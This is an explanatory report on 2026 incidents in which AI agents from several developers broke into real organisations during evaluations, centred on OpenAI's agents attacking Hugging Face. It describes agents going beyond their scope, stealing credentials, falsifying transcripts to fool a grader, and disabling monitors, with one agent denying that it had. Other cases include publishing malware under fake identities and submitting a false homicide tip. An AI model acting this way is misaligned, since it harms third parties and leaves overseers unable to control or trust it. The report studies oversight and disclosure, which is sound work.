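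OpenAI (2026) published a short, preliminary first statement on 21 July and later added dated updates above the original text. Hugging Face, which had already published its own notice, released a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

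| Date | Account | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's notice | An AI agent had broken in and taken credentials; its operator and model were unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | The models were OpenAI's: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | About 17,600 recovered actions, the outside base, and access to five customer datasets |
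| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI's updates | The "pre-release" model was a research prototype; agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | The message board of May, the July outage and the attack on OpenAI's own network |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report and blog post | The late-May sighting, the 27 June alert, the May activity on Hugging Face and the causal account |

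Several phrases in OpenAI's first statement gave a better impression than the later evidence supports. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The team had found activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and connected the two with Hugging Face's help. A reader of the statement could easily think that the team had caught the attack on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although agents had already taken over the package store in June.

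OpenAI opened a security incident about that takeover on 5 July, so it had a record of the takeover when it wrote the first statement, although the people writing the statement may not yet have connected the two events. The public learned of the takeover at the Black Hat talk. Willison's timeline of the talk mentions neither the late-May sighting nor the 27 June alert, which appeared three weeks later in the technical report. The facts that reflected worst on OpenAI's decisions therefore came out last. This does not prove that OpenAI held them back, because a company needs time to establish who knew what. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California alleges in a lawsuit of 16 November that OpenAI made misleading statements, which the company disputes.

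The term "pre-release model" also needed correcting, because it suggested a product that was about to go on sale. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had never planned to release the model, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to the package store on 19 July. The July statement about upcoming models was still accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, but until August readers had no way to know that it left out the package store incident.

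A smaller discrepancy concerns how the agents' messages were deleted from the first message board. According to Willison's summary of the talk, OpenAI deleted them after the July outage, which would suggest that it knew about them. In its August blog post, OpenAI says they were removed as a side effect of rebuilding the store, which fits its claim that the leaders in charge were unaware of the board.

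OpenAI also changed its view of what kind of event this was. On 21 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it was still updating in September, that it first understood the case "primarily as a security issue" and later saw it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The most useful findings in August came from examining what OpenAI had rewarded in training.

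Outsiders were impatient for those findings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Less than a week later, Fortune compared the 23-page report from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its statement. The comparison was a little unfair, since OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report and had a larger investigation to finish. But for a month, Hugging Face's account was much more detailed than OpenAI's.

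### What only Hugging Face could supply

Without Hugging Face's notice, the public would have learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI chose to report it. OpenAI might also have taken longer to understand its own evidence. The credentials it found on 20 July showed that agents had obtained access to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the company able to confirm that somebody had used them.

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal while fighting off the intrusion. It matched these with records from its own servers to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July. More than a quarter took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first breach of Hugging Face's servers, so the total should not be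 read as a count of attacks on Hugging Face. The total also covers only the actions investigators could recover.

Only Hugging Face could establish which customers' material the agents had reached. It identified five datasets and some operational records about searches. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or the related test. OpenAI could list what its agents had downloaded, but it could not inspect Hugging Face's systems to confirm that they had taken nothing else.

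On 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had checked its published software and found no tampering. *OpenAI's technical report* later added that an agent had altered a private code repository and drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code. The change never reached a release, which is consistent with Hugging Face's statement. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that, in general, finding no unauthorised release does not show that nobody had the access to make one.

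The notice also described a problem for defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

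Third parties held some of the evidence. The security firm HiddenLayer (2026) found two public repositories that the agents had used to pass data, and its systems had automatically catalogued the repositories' contents. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog had published release notes listing eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. These records support parts of the companies' accounts that readers would otherwise have to take on trust.

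The intrusion's cause could not be determined from outside evidence alone. In its first notice, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Its later timeline correctly identified an attempt to cheat on a test but still referred to "the agent" in the singular. OpenAI's records showed many agents from separate test runs, and METR, an outside research group, later estimated that about 700 were involved in the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

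### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests that had lacked it. The monitoring software checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that if the present system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is believable. The first breach came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have had to go out by the early hours of 10 July. By then the agents had been using the internet for two days, had rebuilt their message board and had taken over the application on Modal. Their reasoning was also unusually easy to monitor because they wrote openly about what they were doing, even when they were trying to deceive the automatic grader.

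But OpenAI tested the monitors on a case whose answer it already knew, and monitors usually do well on an example that helped shape them. OpenAI does not say which action would have set off the alert, or how many false alarms the monitors produce in an ordinary week. If they produce hundreds, a tired engineer could dismiss a real alert. A more convincing test would use incidents that were not used to tune the monitors.

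The claim also concerns an alert, but OpenAI's main failure was in how it responded to one. An ordinary security tool gave the on-call staff 14 days' warning on 27 June, and they let the run continue. One day's warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders should pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This rule might have made more difference in June than better detection.

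A later case suggests that stopping an agent can still take longer than detecting its escape. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested that allegation.

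## The outside investigation of the same incident

On 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report, three outside researchers published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had much fuller records of the agents' reasoning than Hugging Face did, and unlike OpenAI they had no decisions of their own to defend. But OpenAI decided what they could look at and for how long.

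### Six days with the agents' records

On 29 July, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The company did not pay the researchers, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

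The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's run, including its reasoning, its commands and the results. OpenAI invited the researchers to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, and their understanding of the incident changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day |
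| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | The researchers found that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | They learned who had organised the agents' work, and that agents had falsified some transcripts |

The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split to fit. After piecing these together, the researchers estimated that agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

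OpenAI selected the transcripts, so the researchers needed to check whether any were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three of them. On the third visit, they repeated the test with the larger set of transcripts. They traced 93 messages to the exact command that posted them and linked six more to an agent in the set, which left one unexplained.

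This was a good test because, if OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of a large group of agents, that group's messages would have had no author among the transcripts it provided. With one miss in 100, the missing share could plausibly be as high as about 5%. The test could not detect agents that never posted on the board, and it assumed that OpenAI's copy of the board was complete.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

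In July, OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's timeline was less specific about the kind of cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents focused more on finding out how the test's scorer worked than on stealing solutions.

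The agents worked out their shortcut to the flags within hours of setting up the message board, more than a day before one of them found working Hugging Face credentials. They still worried about the grader, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They called an agent "poisoned" once its transcript contained a flag it had obtained by the shortcut. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face and learn from them how to fool the grader.

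The researchers used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When the classification was limited to one main motive per agent, about 60% were labeled as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier run might show both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

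In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them. A developer can keep solutions off the internet, but that will not stop an agent that already has the answer from disguising how it got it.

OpenAI also reported in August that agents kept attacking after they had their flags, but it drew partly on the outside investigation, so its account is not independent confirmation. OpenAI traced the agents' persistence and cheating to rewards in training, while the outside researchers described what the agents were trying to achieve that week. The researchers could not test OpenAI's explanation because the effects of training were outside their scope.

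The two reports also give different figures for broken tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's targets, or at least 269, cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If both figures are right, models must have "solved" at least 70 or so tasks some other way. That is quite possible, since the scorer checked only the flag, and it means OpenAI's group of 700 solved tasks probably includes some that cannot be solved as intended.

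### How many joined, and what they hid

The outside investigation found that refusals like those OpenAI had quoted were rare. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

That percentage applies to agents that were already using an unauthorised board, mostly to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

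The agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The agents could also be selective about which methods they objected to. One proposed using a hijacked email account to ask a dataset's owner for access. Another agent, which had found the stolen credentials and carried out the first breach of Hugging Face, vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

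No agent in the transcripts reported the attack to a human. A search of the full set found only three to six that considered raising an alarm. One of them noted that it had no user to notify. A way to contact staff might have helped in that case, but other agents saw no need to report anything or posted their concerns on the message board.

Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. They set traps that would send details of the scorer back to the board after their own runs had ended, or tried to crash the software they were supposed to break into. One agent told another to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards other agents. But some of the agents that volunteered already believed they were poisoned and had little to lose, and OpenAI had trained its models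 to accept work from other agents.

The most worrying finding for future investigations is that agents falsified parts of their transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded reply was "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found successful falsification in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, which is a minimum because their search missed at least one case they knew about. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Fortunately, the agents did not try to falsify their chains of thought, and this reasoning made the experiments much easier to recognise.

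The end of the attack is also less clear than the companies' accounts suggest. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all 11 main organisers had stopped. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What OpenAI left out of the inquiry

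OpenAI set the investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The only earlier transcript they saw shows an agent on 26 June discovering a message board that other agents were already using, so agents had started using it before the period the researchers could study. The agents took over parts of OpenAI's own network after that period.

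The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its planned remedies. OpenAI's technical report describes those remedies at length, but the researchers did not see it before publication. They also could not test the internal model under different conditions, because OpenAI had blocked its own staff from using it too.

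OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers had included more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the marked removals.

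OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages it affected. It probably influenced the wording more than the figures, so the report's praise for OpenAI's cooperation deserves more caution than its counts do.

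### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). So they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Safety filters interfered with the analysis, as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them.

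The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, with errors that the researchers took some time to catch. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" because it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) likened this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

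This credulity probably led the researchers to underestimate deception, but they worry that it also made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to be sure. Repeating some of the work with another company's models would have been a useful check, though those models might share some of the same weaknesses.

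### The dispute over independence

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research and a member of the researchers' circle, criticized the terms. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, he said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

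Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She said that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property. Other critics objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could edit the report and decline to invite the same investigators again.

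OpenAI replied that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry". The researchers also called it an excellent precedent, and the record of the three visits partly supports this. OpenAI turned down their detailed request for more data in early August because it would take too long, but supplied most of it after their tests showed how much was missing. It also raised their rate limit on its models tenfold. Without the third visit, the report would have missed the falsified transcripts, which also shows how incomplete the two-day investigation OpenAI first planned would have been.

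The precedent had an early test on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than the summer's. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still withhold information and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The New York Times and Mother Jones' parent company have sued OpenAI, but the two publications' main criticisms concern terms that the researchers and assessors disclosed themselves.

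### Which findings hold up

The narrow scope leaves important questions unanswered, but it does not invalidate the findings about that week. The most reliable finding is the size of the message board, because the researchers identified its users with a simple text search and checked the result against the messages. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because an AI model decided which agents had taken part, but even a large error would still leave hundreds of attackers.

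The falsified transcripts are also hard to dispute, because the records show the false outputs. The general finding about motive is well supported, since the agents already had a way to get the answers, but the 60% and 30% figures are only rough. The quoted reasoning shows that some agents knew the attack was out of scope, but the sample is too small to establish how many did.

The researchers' negative findings are their weakest. They found little sign that agents tried to deceive people, and no case of an agent successfully rewriting its past record. Both findings depend on an AI model that searched the transcripts and tended to take them at face value, even though some of the agents were learning to falsify them.

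## Other incidents disclosed in 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar intrusions. By the next day it had found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Over the next four months, other developers and a British government institute disclosed more cases, several of which had happened before the Hugging Face intrusion.

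### Anthropic's four break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company had searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude, its family of AI models, could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They ran in an environment built by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

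The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real but did not stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for ways to pay for a number before it found a free email service. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

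The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic attributed the three cases mainly to faults in how the tests were run and in the harness (the software that runs a model in a test), and less to a failure of alignment. It said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. It was encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own.

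Six weeks later, in a second report, which Reuters dates to 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written. Its staff had since run resampling experiments, in which they restarted a model partway through the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

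Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In another experiment, staff showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding reasoning, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal research model's decision to stop was also weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model usually continued the attack when staff reran that part of the task.

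The September report also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the real company, a deletion the July post did not mention. It further disclosed that in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. According to the Hindustan Times, the model read a user's personal information.

Anthropic's first search missed the January case because the AI agent it used to find the relevant records overlooked some of them. Staff came across the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. This wider search is more reassuring than the first, but it still relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

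Some of the press still gave the first explanation. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a Next Web article about the second report, concluded that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it", although Anthropic had just retracted its claim to know this.

### One testing company and four developers

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own case in a test run by Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models mistakenly given internet access broke into a real website with the same name as their fictional target. This appears very similar to the Opus 4.7 case. Anthropic did not name the company its model attacked, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models broke into the same one. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on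 test procedures, so they had different expectations about internet access.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular and hacked another company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, again in tests run by Irregular. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google's case was the last of the four to be disclosed, but the break-ins happened in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosure dates therefore give the wrong order for judging whether models were getting worse over the summer.

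After Anthropic's July post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures from two laboratories in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That caution still partly applies, even though OpenAI and Meta disclosed their cases within the following week. The cases at all four developers came from tests involving the same company, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than four cases from unrelated test environments would be.

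### The British test

In the July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), seven models had to find protected data on a simulated network. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions between 25 and 28 July, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most of these actions were part of one agent's failed attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and used false identities. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, claimed that the malicious part was an accident, and posted more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. Another agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and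 used.

AISI learned of the attack on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The GitHub user had probably recognised the malware before then, because the agent had time to respond before AISI stopped it.

AISI and OpenAI describe the agents' instructions differently. AISI writes that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. Henrys reports in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that OpenAI said both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. Both accounts can be true if the prompt forbade some uses of the internet and allowed others, but they give quite different impressions of how clear the limits were.

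Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on 23 October 2026, alongside a further report from AISI. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that it was dealing with real developers was not enough.

Newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested. If the models behave better because they recognise a test, the improvement may disappear on real systems.

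### Government websites

Some of the other agents reached government websites during ordinary training or testing. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it.

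The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The agents had read only public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. On the same day, Transluce, an AI research laboratory, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office.

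Transluce then found failed attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada from 28 May and 9 June. It could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, but they resembled other actions it had linked to the company's agents. OpenAI had not yet confirmed the findings but said it was reviewing them. The Canadian government found no sign that its systems had been compromised. If AI agents were responsible, these were near misses that an outsider found.

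In Anthropic's Philadelphia case, which involved no break-in, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, the model filled in the page's tip form, claiming to remember a person who matched "the description" near the street named there. The Greek news site Reporter.gr reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the model left the name and contact fields blank. The police system marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never saw it.

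The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and "anything destructive", but not form submissions. This explains why the model treated submitting the form as allowed, but does not fully explain why it gave a false witness statement. An agent told to invent example tasks might well invent their contents too, however.

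In the same October report, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company said the cases had minimal impact, but that the same behaviour could do much more damage in more powerful models.

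### Agents that disabled their monitors

OpenAI disclosed several incidents on its own systems or in its training. A model built for long tasks posted to GitHub when it should not have. On 20 September, another agent got past a DNS filter, which restricts the internet addresses a machine can look up. This is presumably the escape described in California's complaint.

Two cases in October happened during internal coding work. CNA reports that on 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system, with instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. It took the instruction as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

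The first agent may have followed an instruction too literally, and the second may have removed the monitor by accident. But OpenAI had also seen several agents start software with monitoring turned off, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". The denial is more worrying than the removal, because a programmer who believed it would have had no reason to put the monitor back.

In the near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, the agent wrote its email-copying scripts after a reset of its context, the text a model has available while it works. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If so, training against one kind of attack helped produce behaviour that resembles another kind, but OpenAI says it is uncertain about the cause.

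### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates for the cases with a known disclosure date. Where only the month of an event is known, the lag is a range or a limit.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication (days after the event) | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23 and 24 July | 27 July, though one was not yet reached | 30 July (at least 91 for the earliest) | Anthropic |
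| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September (at least 221) | Anthropic |
| AISI: actions on GitHub | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August (10) | Probably a GitHub user, who saw the malware |
| OpenAI: website in Irregular's test | July | Not given | Not given | 4 August (at most 34) | Irregular |
| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Not given |
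| Google: three companies | May | Not given | Not given | 18 September (110 to 140) | Not given |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September (98) | OpenAI |
| Attempts on the Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June | Not given | 28 September, by Transluce | 28 September (123) | Transluce |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October (83) | Anthropic |
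| OpenAI: disabled monitors | 3 and 6 October | Not given | Nobody outside OpenAI | After 6 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: email scripts | A few weeks earlier | Not given | Nobody affected | 18 November | OpenAI |

The Australian case has enough dates to show where the time went. OpenAI detected the event of 18 June on 11 August, told the government on 10 September, and the public heard on 24 September:

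$$54 + 30 + 14 = 98 \text{ days}$$

The first 54 days reflect poor detection, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the event. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew about it but had not told the Australian government. That delay is harder to excuse, and Albanese's complaint applies best to it. The last 14 days passed after the government had been told, so OpenAI can't be blamed for all of them. Anthropic, by comparison, contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the break-ins.

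Philadelphia's police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip was unacceptable. It took 81 days for the police to hear about it, but Anthropic knew for only the last nine, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than faster reporting.

Publishing quickly can also make an account less reliable. Anthropic published its July account six days after identifying the incidents, and later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis behind the explanation it withdrew. A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing the facts immediately without committing to an explanation, as AISI did when it wrote that it was not yet certain what its agents had understood.

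### What prompted disclosure

To its credit, Anthropic found its first four cases through its own searches, but it began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face had published its own notice before OpenAI's disclosure, so its decision to go public may have led indirectly to the discovery of break-ins that had gone unnoticed since January. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything themselves.

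A testing partner found OpenAI's website case, and a security alarm alerted AISI to its own case. Google disclosed its three break-ins after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Google may have planned to disclose them anyway, but Meta had disclosed its Irregular case 44 days earlier, so there was a clear precedent for disclosing incidents before a press inquiry.

In two incidents, the affected government made its own announcement after learning of the event from the developer. Albanese announced the Medicare breach himself, and Philadelphia's police released the false tip just before Anthropic's report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the police cited "full government transparency and accountability". Notifying those affected can therefore speed up publication even when the developer would prefer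 to choose the date, because the developer no longer controls who knows.

Transluce's Canadian finding is the only case in the table that became public without the developer first confirming its involvement, and its attribution is the least certain. Journalists and outside researchers can force a company to answer questions, but most of the details in these cases came from organisations that held the agents' records.

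### When misconfiguration and misconduct both explain an incident

Developers often offered a misconfigured test as the cause, while critics pointed to the model's behaviour. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a simple way to separate the two. At each attempt, the chance of a successful out-of-scope action is

$$e = a \times b$$

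where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the action take effect once the agent has tried it.

Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 20 of every 100 runs and half of those tries succeed, for 10 escapes. Closing most of the network connections, so that only a tenth of the tries succeed, cuts the number to two. Training the agent to try only four times instead of 20 also cuts it to two. The open connections and the agent's tendency to try are therefore both correct explanations of the original 10 escapes, and dividing the blame between them by percentage would be meaningless. If the next sandbox is so open that every try succeeds, the untrained agent escapes 20 times and the trained one four times.

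Bouke warns that *a* and *b* do not cleanly separate the agent from its surroundings, because what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers. Still, the formula suggests a test in which investigators change the model while keeping the environment the same, then change the environment while keeping the model the same. If each change on its own would have prevented the incident, both explanations hold.

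The PyPI case passes this test. Anthropic is almost certainly right that the incident would not have happened if the machines had been offline. But in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same, so the model made a large difference. The newer models' rate is still worrying, and a simulation can't show how often they would do this on the real internet.

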